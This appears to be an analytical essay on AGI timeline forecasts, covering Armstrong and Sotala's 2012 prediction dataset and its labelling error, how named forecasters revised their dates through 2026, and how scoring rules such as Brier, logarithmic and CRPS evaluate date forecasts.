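The general public seems to defer much less. In March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen groups of Americans that AI that threatened their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and described experts who predicted that machines could replace many kinds of workers. Participants then estimated when their own jobs would be automated. Professor Anil Menon concludes in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* that Americans' beliefs about the risks of automation are "stubborn".

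### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Sceptics have long joked that AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this using 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. AI Impacts later edited a version of this collection.

The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down. If it gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he took that year, and if it summarised a group of experts, he took the median expert's date. Some people gave dates only for partial AI or for superintelligence, and he used those dates unchanged. He had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" described a range or a deadline.

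The midpoint rule can turn "within forty years" into a prediction of twenty years. It can also put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though AI Impacts points out that people who use these phrases probably don't mean such different dates.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, but Armstrong and Sotala found that many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34 percent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). One explanation they discuss is that a date in this range is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's current career. They described the cluster among experts as weak evidence of a preference for this range.

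Armstrong and Sotala also tested the *Maes-Garreau law*, which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named in 2007. It holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. That is hardly more than the 17 percent or so that would have fallen that close if the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death.

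In a looser version of the law, AI experts place AGI within their own lifetimes. If they did so on purpose, older predictors would give nearer dates than younger ones. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between predictors' ages and the number of years they predicted until AI. Dates near 2030 can't test the idea, because nearly every working researcher can expect to live that long.

### The column that did not record expertise

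The finding that attracted most attention was that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. It came from a mistake in reading a spreadsheet.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The "expert authority" column was one of eight recording how someone had arrived at a prediction, along with causal models, philosophical arguments, the authority of non-experts and others. The "expert authority" label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper, and not to the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had mistakenly used this label to identify experts.

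The "expert" label seems to have covered experts who gave an opinion without reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. AI researchers who argued from a model therefore counted as non-experts, including Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, while Brad Darrach, a journalist, counted as an expert. Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups because they had explained some of their predictions and not others. Since the comparison didn't separate experts from non-experts, it can't show that they predict alike.

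Armstrong then sorted the predictors again by what they actually did. Grace published his figures with the correction.

| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups together | 36% | 22% |

Half of the people outside AI and futurism put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 8 percent of the AGI researchers. People who expect AI soon may be more likely to go into the field, so this difference doesn't show that the researchers were more accurate.

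Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but thought that every group except the last still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The preference is mild among AI researchers outside AGI. Of that group, 27 percent named a date in this range. The figure would have been about 15 percent if the 77 percent who named a date within 75 years had spread their dates evenly. The range also covers fifteen years, while the original covered ten.

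So the cluster remains in a weaker form, but the comparison of experts with non-experts no longer holds. The result on life expectancy is unaffected because it didn't use the faulty column. Armstrong and Sotala also argued, independently of the spreadsheet, that experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right, and that people who forecast the date of AGI have neither advantage.

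They found that 15 failed predictions had been made about as far ahead of their stated dates as the other predictions were. This suggests that forecasters have long had a habit of choosing dates about that far away, but it doesn't show that the open forecasts will fail too. A twenty-year forecast made in 1970 had failed by 2012, whereas one made in 2000 was still open.

Sarma and colleagues still cited the paper in 2026 for the pattern of dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which they call *moving horizon* bias, though they warn that the dataset is limited. The correction leaves this pattern mostly intact. Sarma and colleagues also say that forecasters show it "regardless of when asked", which can be tested against more recent forecasts.

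### Is AGI always the same distance away?

If forecasters habitually place AI a fixed number of years away, their dates should move one year later with every year that passes. Older public predictions come fairly close to this pattern. AI Impacts found in its edited collection of 65 predictions that people writing before and after 2000 placed AI similar distances ahead, although the six earliest forecasts, all from before 1980, were unusually optimistic. The table shows what has happened to some forecasts made since 2020, with approximate distances.

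| Forecaster | Earlier date | Distance then | Later date | Distance then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | 2070, in 2020 | 50 years | 2033, in early 2026 | 7 years |
| Published AI researchers, on HLMI | 2060, in 2022 | 37 years | 2047, in 2023 | 24 years |
| Ajeya Cotra, on transformative AI | 2050, in 2020 | 30 years | 2040, in 2022 | 18 years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2027, in January 2024 | 3 to 4 years | December 2030, in January 2026 | 5 years |
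| Dario Amodei | 2026 or 2027, in January 2025 | 1 to 3 years | 2027 or 2028, in January 2026 | 1 to 2 years |
| Elon Musk | 2025, in 2024 | 1 year | End of 2027, in August 2026 | 1 to 2 years |

The saying does not hold for the first three. The Metaculus figures, which come from Sarma and colleagues themselves, show the time remaining until the forecast date shrinking by 43 years in only six years. 80,000 Hours also reviewed five types of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

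It works better for the last three, who already expected AGI within a few years. Kokotajlo's distance grew slightly before he shortened his timelines again in late 2026. Amodei's stayed at a year or two. Musk's did too, although his targets changed, until he announced in November 2026 that superintelligence was already here. These three are famous partly for their short dates, so they may not be typical. A constant distance can also be a reasonable response to another year without AGI, depending on how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is to arrive in a given year if it hasn't already.

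Other forecasters have kept roughly the same date as it drew closer. The surveyed researchers' median for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022. Legg has kept his date since 2011; it was about 17 years away then and 3 years away in 2025. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey again about three years later, the group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. The change wasn't statistically significant in such a small group, but it shows why a trend among forecasters in general is a poor guide to any one of them.

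Two recent surveys still have medians within the range that Armstrong and Sotala identified, 16 to 25 years ahead, though they asked different people about different events. The researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI 24 years ahead, and the expert panel of 2026 put its own version of AGI 24 years ahead, if it arrives this century. For forecasts made in 2026, the range runs from 2042 to 2051, so a habit of predicting AGI that far ahead might help to explain a date of 2050, but it can't explain a date of 2030.

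## How forecasters revise their dates, and which revisions are reasonable

If a forecaster said in 2024 that AGI was three years away and says the same in 2026, her date has slipped by two years, from 2027 to 2029. Even a forecaster who reasons perfectly can end up with a later date when AGI fails to arrive, so the slip doesn't prove that the original forecast was worthless, though critics often treat it as proof. How much later her date should be depends on how likely she thought AGI was to arrive in each year.

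### What two years without AGI do to a forecast

At the end of 2026, the made-up forecaster gives AGI a yearly hazard of 10 percent until 2030 and 4 percent after that. Suppose 2027 and 2028 pass without AGI and she learns nothing else of relevance. She removes those two years from her distribution and scales up the rest until it adds up to 100 percent again. If *F*(*t*) is the chance she originally gave to arrival by the end of year *t*, her new chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is

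(*F*(2030) − *F*(2028)) ÷ (1 − *F*(2028)) = (0.344 − 0.19) ÷ 0.81 = 0.19.

The table continues the calculation through 2030, assuming that AGI still hasn't arrived.

| At the end of | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median year | Years until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 34% | 2037 | 11 |
| 2027 | 27% | 2040 | 13 |
| 2028 | 19% | 2042 | 14 |
| 2029 | 10% | 2045 | 16 |
| 2030 | 0% | 2047 | 17 |

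Her median moves five years later in the first two years, from 2037 to 2042, although she hasn't changed her estimate of the hazard in any year. It moves more than one year annually because the years to which she gave the highest hazard are passing without AGI. After 2030 her hazard is constant, so for as long as AGI hasn't arrived, her median wait stays at 17 years and her mean wait at 25. A forecaster who gives the same wait every year may therefore be consistent.

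If a forecaster expects the hazard (the yearly chance that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't yet) to rise, her date moves later more slowly than it would under a constant hazard. In the extreme case, someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 keeps that date until 2035. The passage of time alone never moves a median earlier, so a forecaster whose date moves earlier must have some other reason.

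Most forecasters are also unsure of the yearly hazard, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Each year without AGI is evidence for a lower hazard. Suppose a forecaster thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent, so she gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving next year. The chance of two years in a row without AGI is 25 percent if the hazard is 50 percent, and 81 percent if it is 10 percent. After two such years, she should lower her probability that the hazard is 50 percent to 24 percent, and her chance of AGI in the following year falls to 19 percent.

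### Musk and next year

Musk has repeatedly said that AI smarter than humans will come next year or the year after. NDTV reports that in 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years". In a 2025 statement collected by jessicata, he said that digital superintelligence, "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive "next year for sure". By August 2026 he was predicting it by the end of 2027 for digital work, and in September he predicted it for all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. In November he announced that superintelligence was here.

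Apart from the November claim, his dates could reflect a constant, very high hazard. "Probably next year" implies a hazard above 50 percent. At exactly 50 percent, there is a one in four chance that two years in a row pass without AGI, so two misses don't refute him. But the misses should have lowered his estimate of the hazard, as in the example above, and his later predictions still put AGI about as few years away as his earlier ones did.

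"For sure" is harder to defend. Taken literally, it means a probability of 1, which a coherent forecaster can never lower because she has left no room for being wrong. Musk was already talking about the end of 2027 with four months of 2026 left. A harder target doesn't explain the later date, since doing everything digital at a superhuman level is no harder than beating every human at anything.

If superintelligence did arrive by 22 November, his 2025 forecast came true with just over five weeks to spare, and his September forecast was at least a year too late.

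### Hassabis and the missing four years

Hassabis's dates have moved earlier. In 2025 he gave AGI perhaps a 50 percent chance of arriving within five to ten years, according to Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He was still saying five to ten years in December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) compares Hassabis's statements at Davos in January 2026 with those he made at Stanford about four months later. His latest estimate, within three years, comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile. In the profile he also said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

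| Date of statement | Forecast | Years implied | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Perhaps 50% within 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 | All human cognitive abilities | Yeniçağ |
| 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 | Inventing a conjecture or theory of the first rank | jessicata |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | Marcus |
| About the end of May 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | AGI, not defined in the quotation | Marcus |
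| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Free Press Journal |

Between January and October, the midpoint of his range moved more than four years earlier, from the middle of 2033 to the spring of 2029. The passage of time alone should have moved it slightly later.

Part of Hassabis's growing confidence comes from progress with AI agents, according to Tom's Guide. But in January he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as better memory and long-term planning, or *continual learning*, in which a system keeps learning from experience after its training. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved. If researchers had solved one of these problems by October, a large revision would be justified. Hunt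 (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, calls it an open question what technical progress led Hassabis to shorten his estimate.

Marcus agrees with the January forecast and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade, for the reasons Hassabis gave at Davos. Marcus's challenge is fair, because Hassabis hasn't publicly explained which of those reasons no longer holds.

Hassabis may also have changed what he is predicting. At Davos, he said that an AGI would also need physical intelligence, and he mentioned elite athletes. The October definition, as the press reports it, covers only cognitive abilities. If he expects physical intelligence to be the last ability AI achieves, dropping that requirement would make his date earlier without any new evidence about AI progress.

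The size of the revision also depends on which statement comes first. In October 2026 he again used Einstein to illustrate what AGI should do, so his 2025 date for a first-rate conjecture or theory is a fair starting point too. By that comparison, he has barely changed his mind. (The test itself varies between reports. Free Press Journal describes a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 and has to derive general relativity, while Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives it the knowledge of 1901 and asks for Einstein's discoveries of 1905.)

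Hassabis has also acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. If he chooses a date partly for its effect on listeners, it may change with his audience even when his beliefs stay the same.

### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since 2018

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts are much better documented. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of their median dates for AGI, with the reasons where they could find or remember them. The tables also include the group's later updates. The dates are for AGI as the group defines it, except in rows marked otherwise.

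| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Reason or remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Event was the "point of no return", not AGI |
| August 2021 | 2029 | No reason on record |
| December 2022 | 2027 | No reason on record; he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
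| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Progress somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | No separate reason on record |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons, and the impressiveness of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Similar results from three methods; forecast now assumes no deliberate slowdown |

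| Date | Lifland's median | Reason or remark |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Event was transformative AI; he thought people in AI were biased toward short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Not sure; probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly forgotten; he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines |
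| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the *AI 2027* model, and high scores on a test of AI research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results from the two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", presumably evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model's result, adjusted by hand |
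| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Much the same evidence as Kokotajlo |

The April medians are approximate because the AI Futures Project said only that both dates for AGI had moved about a year and a half earlier.

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median nearly three and a half years later, from about the middle of 2027 to December 2030. Under a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of AGI each year if it hasn't already arrived, a year without AGI would have moved his median by one year. The other two and a half years or so came from changes in his beliefs.

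Some reasons are much better than others. Lifland's July 2022 revision followed a clear surprise, since scores on the two benchmarks were higher than he and other forecasters had predicted. His mid-2024 revision is harder to assess. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people in the field were selected for holding them, but three years later, spending time among such people helped shorten his own. He has forgotten the details, so nobody can now tell whether he heard good arguments from them or was influenced by their confidence.

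Several of the later changes came from revisions to the forecasters' own models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Futures Model* that their new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. This is a sensible reason to change a date, but it doesn't mean that AI progress had slowed by three to five years.

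Kokotajlo's revision of April 2026 combined measurement with judgement. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 percent horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months each. His date for the Automated Coder moved forward by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. If doublings were steady, the lower threshold would account for about a third of that change.

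The meaning of the series changed in August, because all the forecasts now assumed no deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that their earlier documentation had implied an allowance for slowdowns such as government intervention, but that they hadn't thought much about it and some of them were assuming there would be none. A forecaster who stopped allowing for slowdowns would get an earlier date without any new evidence.

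Kokotajlo's August figures in the table come from a reader's comment under that update on the AI Futures Project blog. The reader was puzzled that his chance of AGI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25 to 23 percent, and his most likely year had moved from 2027 to 2028, despite the release of strong new models. Elapsed time could explain the lower chance. If he had given AGI a 3 percent chance of arriving between April and August (an invented figure) and it did not arrive, his 25 percent would fall to (25 − 3) ÷ (100 − 3), or just under 23 percent. His median could still move earlier if he now thought AGI more likely to arrive in 2028. Another reader replied that a two-point change means nothing, which is a reasonable view when the numbers are this uncertain.

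The two men have read the same evidence for years and still differ. When asked why, Lifland cited several of the model's inputs and what he called, on the AI Futures Project blog, a "pure vibes-level difference" about how soon progress in coding agents leads to full automation. That intuition affects where each man's series of forecasts starts, and the published reasons for their revisions don't explain where it came from.

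A reader of the AI Futures Project's LessWrong copy of the history suggested that the facts and ways of thinking behind a revision would be more interesting than the new date. In his own case, he came to think during 2025 that some routes to AGI in 2026 or 2027 were more likely and others less likely. His median stayed at about 2032 or 2033, perhaps a year earlier than before, so someone who saw only that date would think he had learned almost nothing.

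### The Metaculus median in 2026

The median for the harder Metaculus question fell from 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. On 4 September 2026 it was February 2033, according to another comment under the August update. If the hazard is roughly constant, the seven months without AGI between the last two figures should have moved the median about seven months later. If the median instead stayed at the beginning of 2033, users had seen enough encouraging news to offset that delay. But the early 2026 figure gives only the year, so rounding could hide a seven-month shift.

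A crowd's median can move even when nobody changes their mind, because new users join and others stop updating their answers. Forecasts on the two Metaculus questions should also be tracked separately. In 2020, Lifland's median on the easier one, about weakly general AI, was 2041. A year later, his median for transformative AI was 2060. Listing both as "AGI" forecasts would make his date appear to have moved 19 years later, although he thinks his 2020 date for AGI was probably already later than 2041.

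### Tests of coherent revision

A coherent forecaster can't expect her probability to move in a known direction. If she is sure that next month's news will raise her probability of AGI by 2030 from 30 to 40 percent, she has reason to say 40 percent today. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about risks from AI, applies the same idea to people who become much more worried each time a better model comes out. Hassabis's "nearer and nearer" is fine as a description of the past year. But if he also expected next year's evidence to move his date earlier again on average, he should have given an earlier date already.

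The rule is about the average change, not the most likely one. In 2027, the made-up forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 will either jump from 34.4 to 100 percent, if AGI arrives, or fall to 27.1 percent. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 27.1 ≈ 34.4.

She is 90 percent sure that her probability will fall, and she is still coherent because the less likely change, a rise, would be much larger. Anyone who studies forecasts before AGI arrives sees only cases where that large rise hasn't happened, and in all of them the probability of AGI by a fixed year should fall if there is no other news. The rule also doesn't apply to medians. For example, she already knows that her median will probably be 2040 a year from now.

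The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in "Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating", provide a way to check the size of revisions as well as their direction. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 percent and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a coherent forecaster,

expected sum of squared changes in *p* = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*).

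To see why, write *p*(1 − *p*) as *p* − *p*². The average of *p* doesn't change, so on average uncertainty falls by as much as *p*² rises. When changes in *p* average zero, the average rise in *p*² equals the average squared change.

The made-up forecaster's initial uncertainty is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.226. It will fall to zero by the end of 2030, when she will know the answer, so the squared changes in her probability should add up to 0.226 on average.

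| When AGI arrives | Chance | Sum of squared changes by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10.0% | 0.43 |
| 2028 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| 2029 | 8.1% | 0.67 |
| 2030 | 7.3% | 0.83 |
| Later or never | 65.6% | 0.03 |

Multiplying each sum by its chance and adding the results gives 0.226, as the formula requires.

Now suppose another forecaster raises her chance of AGI by 2030 from 30 to 50 percent after each exciting release and returns to 30 percent when the excitement fades. Each change, up or down, adds 0.2² = 0.04 to her total of squared changes. After three releases her total is 0.24, which is more than the 0.21 that a coherent forecaster who starts at 30 percent should expect over the whole life of the forecast, yet she is as uncertain as when she began. If many forecasters behaved as she does on many questions, it would be strong evidence that they react too much to news.

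### How far the tests reach in real histories

These calculations need repeated probabilities for the same event and deadline, but most public forecasters give only years or ranges. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives both probabilities for one revision, raising the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15 percent to a bit below 30 percent, and calls these guesses "pretty reflectively unstable".

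Doubling the probability from 15 to 30 percent adds only about 0.02 to the sum of squared changes, and a coherent forecaster who starts at 15 percent should expect a total of 0.13 over all revisions. The revision also raised the writer's uncertainty from 0.13 to about 0.21. This is reasonable because uncertainty has to fall only on average, and surprising news can make a confident person less sure.

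A single forecaster's history can't show much more than this. The made-up forecaster is coherent by construction, yet her total can be anything from 0.03 to 0.83. A real forecaster with a total of 0.5 might be overreacting, or might have lived through an eventful few years. Studying a thousand AGI forecasters wouldn't solve the problem, because they are all waiting for the same event and hearing the same news. A better study would follow each forecaster across many unrelated questions.

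The direction of past revisions is a weaker clue. If a forecaster reacts fully to each piece of news, moving the date earlier once shouldn't make another move in that direction more likely. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. He may have reacted too little each time and had to catch up later. But one in sixteen isn't very rare, the 2021 figure refers to a slightly different event, and several of the moves may be delayed effects of one surprise, the rapid progress of language models.

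### Do forecasters just follow the latest release?

A common complaint is that people shorten their timelines after an impressive release and lengthen them when a few months pass without one. Kokotajlo's record fits this description fairly well. He moved his dates later during 2025, after what he called the pretraining slowdown, and earlier in 2026, after a run of strong coding models. New models come out several times a year, as everyone expects, and a forecaster who also expected steady improvement has no reason to change her date when it happens.

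Defenders reply that the releases carried information. Carlsmith accepts that a reaction makes sense if people didn't expect AI to get so much better so soon. A result is informative to the extent that it differs from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months, and the best model today has a horizon of 4 hours. She then expects a horizon of 16 hours eleven months from now. If a new model reaches 16 hours by then, it shouldn't change her date, though it may amaze the public. If it reaches 27 hours, the horizon has been doubling every four months, and she should probably move her date earlier. A quiet period can also be informative if she expected something to happen in it.

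By this standard, the best reason for the April 2026 revision was that agentic coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. The complaint applies more to lowering the threshold because Opus 4.6 was impressive, since an impression of a model is hard to compare with an earlier prediction.

Reversals would also be a sign of overreaction. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, then about two years earlier by August 2026. He may have made too much of the slow months, or progress may really have been slow in one year and fast in the next. The August forecast was also conditional on no deliberate slowdown, which may account for some of the move to an earlier date. One reversal isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

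Forecasters could make it easier to judge whether a revision is reasonable by writing down, before a model's release, what score they expect and how far a better or worse one would move their date. A fixed schedule also helps, because it keeps the timing of revisions from depending on how excited forecasters are at the moment. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, though its second update came out half a quarter late.

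## How to score a date when the outcome is known, and while it is still open

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was about mid-2029 and Lifland's was about mid-2033. If AGI arrives in mid-2031 and nobody disputes it, both will have missed by about two years. Kokotajlo would be closer if it arrived a year earlier, and Lifland if it arrived a year later. Counting the years of error is the most obvious of several ways to score a date, and a forecaster who knows which one the judges will use may have reason to state a different year.

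### Penalties for a bare year

Let *x* be the year a forecaster states and *t* the year AGI arrives. Her *absolute error* is |*x* − *t*| and her *squared error* is (*x* − *t*)². *Quantile loss* charges one rate for dates that are too early and another for dates that are too late. For a level α between 0 and 1,

loss = α(*t* − *x*) if AGI arrives after the stated year,

loss = (1 − α)(*x* − *t*) if it arrives in that year or before.

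A lower score is better for all three. Suppose a forecaster names 2029 as the year by which AGI has a 25 percent chance of arriving, so α is 0.25. She scores 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 if AGI arrives in 2035, six years after 2029, and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 if it arrives in 2027, two years before.

Moving the stated year one year later raises this loss by 1 − α if AGI has arrived by the original year and lowers it by α if it hasn't. The move lowers the expected loss as long as the chance of arrival by the original year is below α, so the best answer is the year in which that chance reaches α. When α is one half, the loss is half the absolute error, so the best answer under absolute error is the median. Under squared error, the best answer is the mean. Squared error grows much faster with distance, so a small chance of a very late arrival moves the best answer later.

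The made-up forecaster with a 10 percent hazard until 2030 and 4 percent afterwards can calculate in advance how each of her three summary years would score. The table uses her own probabilities.

| Year she states | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Chance of missing the exact year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, her most likely year | 18.8 | 909 | 90.0% |
| 2037, her median | 15.8 | 632 | 97.9% |
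| 2046, her mean | 17.2 | 554 | 98.6% |

Each column has a different winner, and other penalties favour stranger answers. Gneiting warns that percentage error, which businesses often use, favours severe underestimates. It divides the error by the actual value, which seems fair for AGI because missing by five years is worse when the wait was two years than when it was forty. But the made-up forecaster would do best under it by stating 2028 (if an arrival in 2027 counts as a wait of one year), although she gives AGI an 81 percent chance of arriving after 2028.

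The last column of the table is the average of a hit-or-miss score, which is 0 for the right year and 1 for any other. It rewards stating the most likely calendar year, but it is crude. If AGI arrives in 2029, forecasts of 2028 and 2090 both score 1.

The hit-or-miss score also stops working when the answer is an exact moment on a continuous scale, because every forecast then misses. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no score rewards stating the most likely moment for every continuous distribution, even if each distribution has only one peak. Their argument starts from an almost flat distribution, such as one where AGI is about equally likely to arrive at any moment between 2027 and 2037, with a very slight peak in March 2028. A score that works must give March 2028 a lower average penalty than June 2035. If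 the slight peak is in June 2035 instead, the order must reverse. But as the peaks shrink, the two distributions approach the same flat one, so both dates must have the same average penalty under it. The same is true for every interval that contains both dates, and the proof uses this to show that the penalty can't depend on the stated date.

Accepting a range of outcomes as correct avoids the problem but changes what the forecaster is asked to predict. Gneiting describes a rule for predicting how long patients will live, under which a prediction of two months counts as right if death comes after one to four months. Under the same rule, a prediction that AGI is four years away would be right if AGI took between two and eight years. The forecaster does best by choosing the window most likely to contain the true date, and the single most likely date needn't be at its centre.

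### Three probabilities for the end of 2030

Ana gives AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, Ben 35 percent and Carla 5 percent. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability of arrival, *p*, and the outcome, which is 1 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't. The *logarithmic score* is −ln *p* if AGI arrives by then and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both scores.

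| Forecaster | Brier, AGI arrives | Brier, no AGI | Logarithmic, AGI arrives | Logarithmic, no AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| Ben, 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.43 |
| Carla, 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 3.00 | 0.05 |

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

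*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

She can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The gap has to be squared because, if the penalty were the plain gap between *p* and the outcome, Ana would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest 70 percent and only 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If AGI arrives, Carla's Brier score is 0.90 and her logarithmic score is 3.00. Had she said 1 percent, they would have been 0.98 and 4.61. The Brier score never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic score has no upper limit. If Patterson is wrong that there is "zero chance" of missing AGI by the end of 2026, his Brier score will be 1 and his logarithmic score will be infinite, which no later success could offset. *Countdown Regression* (2018) treats this harshness as a drawback. It is one if people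 say "zero" loosely, but the penalty seems about right for someone who is meant to be giving a probability.

### Scoring the whole distribution

A probability for one deadline ignores what the forecaster thinks about every other year. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, uses all of them. In a simple yearly version, somebody asks on 31 December of every year whether AGI has arrived yet, works out the Brier score of the forecaster's probability for that date, and adds up the results. With time running continuously, the sum becomes an area:

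CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − *A*(*s*))² d*s*,

where *F*(*s*) is the forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by time *s*, and *A*(*s*) is 0 before the actual arrival and 1 from then on. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists both this score and the Brier score as *strictly* proper, which means that any dishonest forecast has a worse expected score than the honest one.

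If AGI arrives in 2029, the made-up forecaster's yearly score starts with 0.10² = 0.01 for 2027 and 0.19² ≈ 0.04 for 2028. She gave a 27.1 percent chance that AGI would have arrived by 2029, so that year adds (1 − 0.271)² ≈ 0.53. The year 2030 adds 0.43 and all later years together add 5.06, for a total of 6.1. The score is in years, and someone who named a single year with complete certainty would score exactly their absolute error. The made-up forecaster therefore does about as well as someone who had predicted 2035 with certainty.

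A rival who gives AGI a constant 6.2 percent annual hazard has the same median, 2037, but gets a better ranked score, 5.7. The made-up forecaster does worse because she thought AGI was more likely to take many decades. The logarithmic score, which here uses only the probability of the year in which AGI arrives, favours her by 2.51 to 2.91, because she gave 2029 a probability of 8.1 percent and the rival gave it 5.5. Both scores are proper, meaning that they favour the true distribution on average, but as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out, proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Judges should therefore choose the score before they know the outcome.

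Another weakness of the full ranked score is that it becomes infinite if a forecaster gives "never" any chance and AGI then arrives. The sum adds a penalty for that chance in every later year, without end. Stopping the sum at a fixed date keeps the score finite and also makes it usable before AGI arrives.

### Scores for a question that is still open

An outcome is *censored* if people know only that it lies after a certain date. Today AGI's arrival is censored for anyone who thinks it hasn't happened yet. Statisticians have long worked on this problem because it also comes up with patients who are still alive when a medical study ends and with machines that haven't broken down yet.

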